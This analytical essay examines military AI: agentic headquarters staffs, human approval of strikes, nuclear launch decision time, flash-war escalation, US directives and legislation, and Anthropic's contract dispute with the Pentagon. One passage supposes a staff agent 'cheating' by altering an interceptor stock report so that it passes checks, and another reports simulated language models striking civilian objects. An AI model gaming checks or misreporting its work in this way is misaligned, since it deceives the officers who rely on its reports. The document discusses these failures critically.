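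*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS study by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues that American headquarters still follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model and are too slow. Large central staffs are also vulnerable, because China plans to disrupt American command networks with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range strikes. The study compares three designs for smaller staffs with AI support and finds that the one it calls "adaptive" works best. It concludes that small staffs produce better options faster than large ones. The Pentagon's AI office funded the work, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, one of the Thunderforge contractors.

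A small headquarters is easier to hide and so more likely to survive, which is a good reason to want one however fast the fighting is. But Jensen and Strohmeyer also want people to verify the agents' recommendations and take over if the network fails, and a staff small enough to hide may have too few people to do either.

A better argument for letting agents act is that, as with target lists, their proposals could arrive faster than anyone can approve them. Ohlund points out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to carry out a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for the commander who does. If software produces many more options, that commander could let colonels approve some of them or let the software carry out the routine ones.

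Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) makes a vendor's case for what the company calls agentic warfare. It argues that keeping humans "in the loop" stalls action and that commanders should move "on the loop". However, it says a commander on the loop receives higher-level courses of action "for decision". If nothing happens until the commander decides, he is still in the loop as this report defines it.

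Scale AI expects agents to take more consequential actions over time, with commanders stepping in only for the most crucial decisions. In one of its examples, an agent detects the first sign of an attack and triggers others to check it. The system then alerts staff, redirects surveillance aircraft and prepares countermeasures for the commander's approval, so only the countermeasures would need his approval.

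### Why most staff work can wait

Faster planning helps only until transport becomes the bottleneck. In the resupply example, the officer's ten minutes add less than 3 per cent to a six-hour delivery, and crews could start loading while she reads. Scale AI compares its advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's, but that comparison leaves out the time it takes to deliver interceptors by truck.

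Reading all 200 daily requests at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, or a day's work for just over four officers. A division can spare four officers if it thinks the check is worthwhile, but a headquarters that has cut its staff to twenty may not be able to. The smaller staffs that Jensen and Strohmeyer favour would therefore create pressure to drop the approval step.

Some staff work is urgent. One of the problems in DASH 3 was to reroute aircraft whose home base had been damaged. If the aircraft had 15 minutes of fuel to spare, a crew that needed 19 minutes to plan the new routes would be too late. Software that proposed a plan within a minute would leave at least 14 minutes for an officer to check it and pass it on, so in this case the agent would create time for human approval.

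Responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants the military to treat agents as subordinates that follow a commander's intent even when they can't contact the commander. But he accepts that an agent, unlike a person, doesn't become accountable by being given a position, so the commander must take responsibility for every authority and risk.

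A three-month standing approval could cover 18,000 requests at 200 a day. An inquiry could fairly ask the commander why she chose the approval's limits, but she could hardly explain why any particular convoy took its route. That may be acceptable for deliveries of spare parts, but it is much less acceptable for a decision to leave a town undefended.

### How far a good record can be trusted

The case for caution applies even to capable models, because success on hard tasks is poor evidence that an agent will handle easy ones. The best DASH 3 tool outperformed military crews, and Nichols cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts. But the same model failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

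Nichols suggests that agents should qualify for each task separately. Hegseth's strategy makes that harder to keep up, because it calls for the newest models to be available within 30 days of public release. In the resupply example, the commander based her standing approval on a month of good drafts. If a new model replaces the old one the following week, her approval will be based on drafts the new model didn't write.

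Different models can behave very differently in the same role. Drinkall put three language models in command of countries in 90 simulated crises and recorded what they attacked. All three broke the legal rule against targeting civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on.

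These were general-purpose models without military adaptation, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the rates are a poor guide to what Agent Network would do. The simulations also measured the models' own choices, which a commander with a legal adviser might not have approved. The gap between models matters more for today's systems, because replacing one model with another can change how a headquarters treats civilians even if nobody changes its rules.

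An agent can also cheat by appearing to complete a task without doing it properly. AGAMOTTO's simulated squads did something similar when they collected points for approaching the enemy but killed nobody. If a staff agent cheated on 1 per cent of the division's 200 daily requests, that would be two a day, or 20 a day at 10 per cent. These rates are only illustrative.

Cheating is harder to catch than an ordinary mistake because the result can pass the usual checks. An agent told to keep every battery above a minimum stock of interceptors might alter the stock report instead of sending more. The report would look normal to the officer, who would have to compare it with the actual number of missiles at the battery to find the change.

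A commander can still measure a new model's error rate before extending a standing approval to it. If officers check 300 of its drafts against the missiles actually held at the depots and batteries and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At ten minutes a draft, this would take 50 hours for each new model, plus the time to count missiles. A clean result would be a reasonable basis for letting the agent order more interceptors, since a mistake would usually mean a late or wasted delivery, but a poor one for letting it redraw the defended area, especially if all 300 drafts came from a quiet month.

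## What holds militaries back when time is short?

Under American plans, the president still gives the order for nuclear retaliation, and Soviet leaders considered an automatic system but apparently rejected it. Yet this should be the strongest case for automating a decision because of speed. The decision has to be made within minutes, hundreds of missiles could be lost in a delay, and a computer could give the order in less than a second.

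### How long a president has

Missiles fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and missiles from submarines near the coast might need half that. Many American missiles stand in silos whose positions Russia knows. Launch on warning means firing them after satellites and radars report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, traces how the option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It cites a 1975 study which found that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Subtracting that from the flight times gives a rough budget:

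| | Attack from Russian territory | Attack from submarines near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 15 min |
| American missiles launch and climb away | 7 min | 7 min |
| Left for detection, assessment, briefing and decision | 23 min | 8 min |

Analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than 10 minutes, which suggests that the other steps take at least 13 of the 23 minutes. Against a submarine attack, those steps alone would use up the 8 minutes unless the staff worked much faster.

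In that time, the president would join an emergency conference, hear what the sensors had detected, choose a plan and identify himself with a code. His advisers cannot overrule him, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. But no missile leaves its silo unless he orders it, which makes the system an example of management by consent.

The president can wait, unlike the warship's officer, because launching on warning does not stop the warheads already on their way. It mainly saves the silo missiles from destruction, and submarines could still retaliate the next day. Suppose one in 100 of the warnings that reach a president is false. By the rule for choosing a default, holding fire is better if a mistaken launch is more than 99 times as bad as losing the silo missiles, and starting a nuclear war by accident surely is.

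### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The autumn was tense, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge, "just sat there for a few seconds", he later told the BBC (quoted in WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017). His crew found no fault in the equipment but could not see a launch in the satellite's pictures. Petrov reported a false alarm.

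Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, which had officially entered service only nine months earlier, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Investigators later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks popular accounts exaggerate when they say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the alarm had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff, the top military headquarters. Even if everyone there had believed it, the most they would have done was send a "preliminary command", which would have made the launch system able to carry out a launch order but was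 not itself that order. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

The Soviet Union therefore had two protections that night: a procedure that did not rely on the warning and an officer who doubted it. His best reason for doubt came from outside the satellite data. Programmers could have written a rule about small attacks into the software, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

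The procedure also worked when a person, rather than a faulty sensor, caused a false alarm. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Soviet Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack appeared at headquarters as high as the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had begun the launch procedure.

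People are not always as careful as Petrov was. Less than four weeks before his alarm, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Human judgment worked better in Petrov's case, perhaps partly because the nuclear warning procedure gave several headquarters time to find a mistake.

### What Perimeter left to people

Leaders who wait for nuclear explosions may die in them. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a backup way of sending the launch order. As Podvig describes the arrangements, it would have worked roughly like this:

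1. In a crisis, the leaders send the preliminary command, which also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
2. The post confirms that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
3. It establishes that the leaders and the General Staff's main command post are gone.
4. Somebody at the post assesses the situation and decides whether to retaliate.
5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters take off and send the order directly to the silos, bypassing the headquarters in between.

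The fourth step is disputed. Blair (1993) wrote in an American newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. RAND, an American think tank, has also called it automated and able to launch without real-time commands from national leaders. But it could launch without those commands even if an officer in a bunker made the decision, as in Engadget's account, *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*.

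The documents suggest that Perimeter, the Soviet retaliatory system, kept an officer in the launch process. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's military industry department, complaining in 1985 that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would be unlikely to have complained if Perimeter were already fully automated. Podvig concludes that the Soviet system never operated fully automatically, although he says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

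Perimeter probably kept the approval step but moved it from the country's leaders to a much more junior officer. It automated step 5, so the order no longer depended on intermediate crews. Two Soviet veterans quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* said the purpose was to restrain their own side. A leader who knew that somebody would retaliate after his death had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

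### How nuclear forces made waiting safer

Submarines give leaders the same assurance. A missile submarine at sea is hard to find, so it can fire hours or days after an attack. NTI puts its launch process at 12 minutes, compared with two for a land-based missile, but the extra ten minutes hardly matter if the submarine is likely to survive. Bombers can leave their bases during a crisis, and trucks can spread missiles across a forest. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who thought the threat to 80 targets was enough to deter an attack had no need to launch early to save the other missiles.

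In 2018 Congress asked for a study of how to give the president more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, identified four approaches: get more time, use it better, reduce the need for a quick decision, or give up the option of making one. They recommended earlier warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and communications that can survive an attack. They rejected giving up prompt launch, because an enemy might then be more willing to attack and because a quick strike might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

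Opponents of prompt launch argue that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president unable to launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Chambers and colleagues themselves call the US nuclear posture highly survivable. If they are right, prompt launch adds little to deterrence, and the case for it depends mostly on destroying enemy weapons or on the fear that the president will lose contact with his forces. More reliable communications would reduce that fear without requiring faster decisions.

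These methods work only while the forces remain hard to destroy. If a rival's software became good at finding submarines and mobile launchers, the country that owned them would again have to choose between using them early and losing them. Automation on one side could then pressure the other to act quickly, even if neither had automated the decision to launch.

### What three governments have promised

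In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

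The sentence covers only the decision, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses. Johnson argues that such decision support would itself be destabilising, because it would replace critical thinking, empathy and intuition. His concern applies most to the submarine attack in the table. A president who has almost no time and sees one recommended response still makes the decision, but may have little basis for rejecting the recommendation.

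The Trump administration has kept the American position. The encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control* quotes a senior defence official who said in February 2026 that the department's policy was still to have a "human in the loop". Some members of Congress want to put a similar rule into law.

A broader understanding with China, going well beyond nuclear weapons, may now exist. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But this is Bessent's account, and neither side has explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The wording could also allow a swarm to hunt for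 its own targets, as long as an officer launched it.

Russia was not a party to the 2024 statement. Its published doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, which implies human control but doesn't rule out an automatic backup. Since 2020 the doctrine has allowed nuclear use if Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. The wording permits launch on warning, but Podvig thinks its purpose may be to make attackers uncertain and that the basic Soviet procedure has probably survived.

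Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed in November 2026 that a nuclear war must never be fought, but announced no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting algorithms launch nuclear weapons, but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. These promises fit what the three countries already want, since none of them gains much from an automatic launch while its forces can survive an attack. The promises would offer less protection if those forces became vulnerable.

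### Could automated forces start a war by accident?

Even if humans kept control of nuclear launch, automated conventional forces could still start a war that nobody had ordered. Paul Scharre calls this danger a "flash war," in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that the fighting spreads before their commanders understand it.

Suppose two navies have uncrewed boats in the same strait, and a software fault makes one boat fire a single missile. Each side's boats are programmed to answer with 1.5 times as much fire as they last received, so the tenth reply is about 58 missiles. If each reply takes 3 seconds, the exchange reaches that point in half a minute. If an officer spends five minutes approving each reply, it takes 50 minutes, which is long enough for officials to telephone the other capital and change the rule their boats follow. If each side's boats answered with only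 0.8 times the fire they received, the exchange would die out at any speed.

Scharre's model is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Its program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Other traders' computers rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The times below come from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

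| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | The program begins to sell |
| 2.32 to 2.45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts. Long-term investors as a whole sell 80,000 and buy only 50,000 |
| 2.45 and 28 seconds | The exchange's software halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| After the pause | Prices stabilise and begin to recover |
| 2.51 | The program stops |

The program still had around 40,000 contracts to sell after the pause, and it sold them in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before. Prices rose anyway because buyers had returned. The pause worked because it gave the other participants a moment to reconsider, even though nobody corrected the program that had set off the fall. In his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton, a regulator, called such pauses "deep breath mechanisms" and wanted more of them.

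Nobody in a war can pause both sides at once, as the exchange could pause every buyer and seller. If only one navy's boats paused for five seconds, that navy might lose them, which is the problem in the two payoff tables. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon, but a navy can't undo the sinking of a boat. And low prices attract buyers, whereas casualties often give governments a reason to keep fighting.

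In other respects, the comparison makes war look faster than it is. Boats have to travel, and they run out of missiles. If each side in the strait had 40 missiles, neither could fire the salvo of 58. A flash war would probably begin as a short clash between forces already close together. It would become a longer war only if governments sent more forces, a choice they would make while angry and badly informed. A direct line between the governments would help at that point. The United States and China have agreed to set one up for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It would be far too slow to interrupt the first exchange of fire.

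Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons will spread easily and are likely to increase both crisis instability, where each side has a reason to strike first, and the risk of escalation. In the strait, whichever side fires first may destroy the other's boats before they can fire back, so both navies have a reason to let their software shoot on slight evidence. This mechanism is plausible, but there is no public record of two automated forces fighting each other in this way, so its likelihood is a matter of judgment. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, concludes that the strategic and ethical risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the military benefits.

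*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a fictional crisis in East Asia. Players could set how autonomously their forces acted, and some changed the setting to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

This result shows one way that escalation could happen, but not how often it would. People had to imagine what the machines would do, so the outcome partly reflects their expectations. There was also no matching game without autonomous forces for comparison, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 with a stronger design, a randomised trial among players with at least ten years' national security experience. But those games varied what players knew about a rival's AI, so they tested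 how people react to uncertainty rather than how two sets of software interact.

In RAND's game, players used autonomy as a signal. Raising the level of autonomy was meant to frighten the other side into backing down. A human opponent might understand the signal if he noticed it, but his software would detect only that the boats had begun to respond faster.

### Do these restraints survive automated rivals?

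Fear of friendly fire led the U.S. military to restore the approval step for Patriot in 2003. As rivals automate, more drones on both sides mean more friendly objects to hit by mistake. But larger raids also make holding fire more dangerous, so the fear of friendly fire is likely to restrain militaries least during a mass attack.

Commanders also like to keep control, partly because they have seen equipment fail. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the others realised that the order was a mistake. Software would probably have obeyed the order at all 30 centres. Perry World House adds that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, which may delay automation by years even when the technology is ready. But this restraint weakens each time automation appears to succeed, as it did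 among Patriot's users after 1991, and a rival's progress can weaken it further.

Enemy deception becomes a stronger reason for caution. An opponent with cheap drones can probe a defence a hundred times a night and record what makes it fire. If the software always reacts the same way to the same signals, the opponent can learn how to make it waste interceptors or fire towards an airliner. Human approval helps against this only if the person has a second source of information, as Petrov did, and the enemy has not manipulated that source too.

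Allies can also impose limits. In coalition air campaigns, a country may appoint an officer, known as a red card holder, who can refuse a target on its behalf. That officer cannot refuse a target that software selects after launch, so a force that needs an ally's aircraft or runways has a practical reason to keep approving targets individually. That reason remains even if a rival automates, but an ally whose own cities are under attack may stop insisting on individual approval.

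## What do laws, policies and contracts require?

Commanders and allies can drop their objections in the middle of a war. A written rule should be harder to drop, but it preserves human approval before a weapon fires only if it requires that approval. Many rules require a person to supervise a weapon or be accountable for it, and a weapon that fires unless someone stops it can meet both requirements.

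### The overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new text had become public by early December.

The Pentagon may have finished a new version of the directive without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. If so, Congress should know. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to inform the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and give its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Until a new version takes effect, the 2023 text presumably still applies, including its exemption for defences against saturation attacks.

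The memorandum gives some idea of what the new version may say, because the two must be consistent. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and for AI systems that people can control. The White House defines a system as controllable if people can watch its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action" when needed. An officer with a veto button can do that, but arguably so can an officer who can only switch off a gun after its first burst, because outcomes are seen afterwards.

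The rewrite must also ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the memorandum describes as a succession of individuals. That seems to rule out giving software its own command. It does not stop a captain from putting her ship's missiles in automatic mode, because she is using her own authority.

The memorandum therefore leaves the Pentagon free to keep or drop the approval step. This choice matters most for weapons that can already operate with or without human approval. Just Security notes that only doctrine and policy keep some of these weapons semi-autonomous. For those weapons, a policy change could remove the approval step without any change to the hardware.

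NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The official who said the Pentagon still had this policy spoke in February, four months before the cancellation. The public version of the ban is gone, though a classified annex may well repeat it, and nothing suggests that the administration wants a computer to launch missiles.

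### What Congress has asked for

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This is the only provision in the draft that clearly preserves human approval. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had separately proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which the provision leaves out.

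For other weapons, the draft requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in or end an engagement, and take manual control if something fails. A ship's defence in automatic mode could meet these requirements. The Arms Control Association mentions no minimum time for a veto, so a system that allowed only two seconds might comply. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

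The requirement could be harder to meet for drones that lose their radio links. An operator cannot intervene once a Harpy is beyond radio contact or a quadcopter has cut its own link. The makers might argue that a timer that ends the mission counts as a method of termination. If the Pentagon rejected that argument, the law would restrict autonomy that results from jamming more than autonomy that results from speed.

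Two provisions about records may prove more useful than those about control. Weapons would have to store the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such records, investigators could probably have determined whether a person approved the shot at the British Tornado in 2003. Reports of near misses might also have warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode after 1991, when close calls with friendly aircraft were known only through anecdotes.

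The draft would make the Pentagon's testing office check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The draft becomes law only if the House and Senate agree on a common text and the president signs it.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, also worried mainly about testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was enough time to analyze how a rewrite might increase the danger to American troops. He feared friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised a risk that critics of autonomous weapons seldom mention, which is that an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily tested weapon into causing an accident, because a country that hosts American bases might close them afterward.

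Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm. His letter is about the speed of development, and he does not ask for a person to approve every target. But slower testing could indirectly protect human approval, since testers may find that a weapon is unsafe without it.

Congress already requires the Pentagon to report when it waives the directive's senior review. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the defence secretary 30 days to report any waiver, with the reason, the expected duration and a description of the weapon. Thirty days is a long time in a modern air campaign. If the Pentagon had waived the review for a new weapon when the war with Iran began on 28 February, its report would have been due on 30 March, by which time American forces had hit about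 13,000 targets.

Exempt weapons need no waiver, so this law would not require a report on a new automatic defence for a base. Congress also receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, until the end of 2029. These reporting duties may embarrass the Pentagon if it carelessly abandons the approval step, but they cannot prevent it from doing so.

### Anthropic's refusal

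Companies can also set rules by attaching conditions to what they sell. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required a similar clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

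Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run them. By that reasoning, a more reliable model could one day make Anthropic's restriction on this use unnecessary. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say in how the military fights. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about whether refusing to sell a product for a particular use amounts to making a military decision.

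The government's side has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The government's lawyer similarly warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An officer who has planned around a model would not want to learn of a new restriction during a battle. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government can simply stop buying from a supplier it distrusts.

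Hegseth told Anthropic to accept his terms by 27 February or he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. In March the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

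Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
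| Main reason | The government punished the company for criticising it | The department had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

The district judge thought it significant that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract afterwards. She also held that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. The appeals court considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

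Anthropic's win in San Francisco did not remove the other designation, because the laws are separate. A senior Pentagon official said afterwards that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

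CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Its worry is plausible even though it took a side. Other suppliers that saw what happened to Anthropic might decide not to ask for limits at all.

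### What a supplier's terms can secure

Anthropic's restriction relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow it. The district court found that the company could not technically enforce the restriction or directly see how the Pentagon used its models. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon that fired without approval, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports.

The restriction also did not apply to most of the systems in which the speed of combat has removed the approval step. Phalanx and Patriot were firing automatically decades before language models existed. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

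On 28 February, the day after Trump's ban, Claude was reportedly suggesting targets in Iran through Maven. Anthropic had no contractual ground to object, because its restriction allowed this use as long as people approved the strikes, even if they had very little time for each one.

What such a restriction covers also depends on its wording. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with a human out of the loop and classes those with a human on the loop separately. If a contract banned only "fully autonomous" weapons in that sense, it might still allow a weapon whose supervisor had two seconds to veto its actions.

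A limit inside the model would be harder to ignore than one in a contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners solved the problem. A model that refused to select people as targets would stop an officer in the same way until somebody retrained or replaced it.

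But NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. It isn't clear whether a refusal the supplier built in before delivery would break this rule, but a cautious supplier would probably assume that it would.

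A supplier can still offer information. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, and Amodei sent officials a detailed account of his proposed guardrails and the reasons for them. A buyer can act on such advice without giving the supplier a veto, but it can also buy from a company that offers no advice.

### Britain, NATO, China and the United Nations

American allies use phrases that resemble the Pentagon's. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, has collected several. The British armed forces operate under "appropriate human oversight", a phrase from a 2024 publication on military AI. Wider British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", exercised through involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

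None of these phrases specifies when a person must give approval. "Oversight" fits a supervisor with a veto at least as well as an officer who approves each shot. NATO's wording requires someone to be responsible, and the commander who switched a system to automatic would qualify. "Meaningful human control" sounds stricter, but the reference to context allows a minister to argue that a few seconds of supervision are meaningful when missiles are incoming.

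China has proposed a very narrow prohibition. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do things that people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, as China seems to intend, then any weapon that can be switched off is acceptable. China could therefore support such a ban and still field any weapon that fires unless somebody stops it.

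The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has discussed stricter limits, including those its chair set out in April on where a weapon may operate and how people can deactivate it. Even the chair's limits would let people approve a weapon's use in an area in advance. The group decides by consensus, so the states with the most advanced weapons can block any text they dislike.

Governments also met in February 2026 in A Coruña, Spain, for a summit on responsible military AI. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration of principles. The United States and China, the two largest military powers, did not. When automated mistakes can do serious harm, a state benefits from restraint if it expects its rival to show restraint too, but a declaration that neither country endorsed gives them little reason to expect that of each other.

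### Testing "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The key phrase in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Senate committee's draft repeats. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. Someone has to assess the situation and choose to deploy the weapon, which may then act by itself.

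In the earlier warship example, eight fast missiles are on their way. The captain knows that an attack is likely and that no friendly aircraft should be coming from the north-east. She sets the ship to fire automatically at anything low and fast from that direction for the next two minutes. She meets the standard because she has decided how, when, where and why the ship will fire, and few people would want a rule that stopped her.

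Suppose a headquarters plans to destroy mobile missile launchers over the next three days. Its commander studies the area, chooses a swarm of drones and releases them for nine hours with orders to attack any launcher they find. She has also decided how, when, where and why to attack. If the drones have passed their reviews and stay within the limits she set, she appears to meet the standard too, although civilian trucks may have entered the area since she last looked at it.

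The captain gave up individual approval because she had no time for it once the missiles were coming. The commander had days. She could have sent the drones to find the launchers and approved each attack when the pictures came back, as long as the radio link held. The directive's wording allows both decisions. A strict lawyer might argue that more judgment is appropriate when there is more time, but the directive does not state this explicitly, and the commander who wants to hit more targets helps decide what is appropriate.

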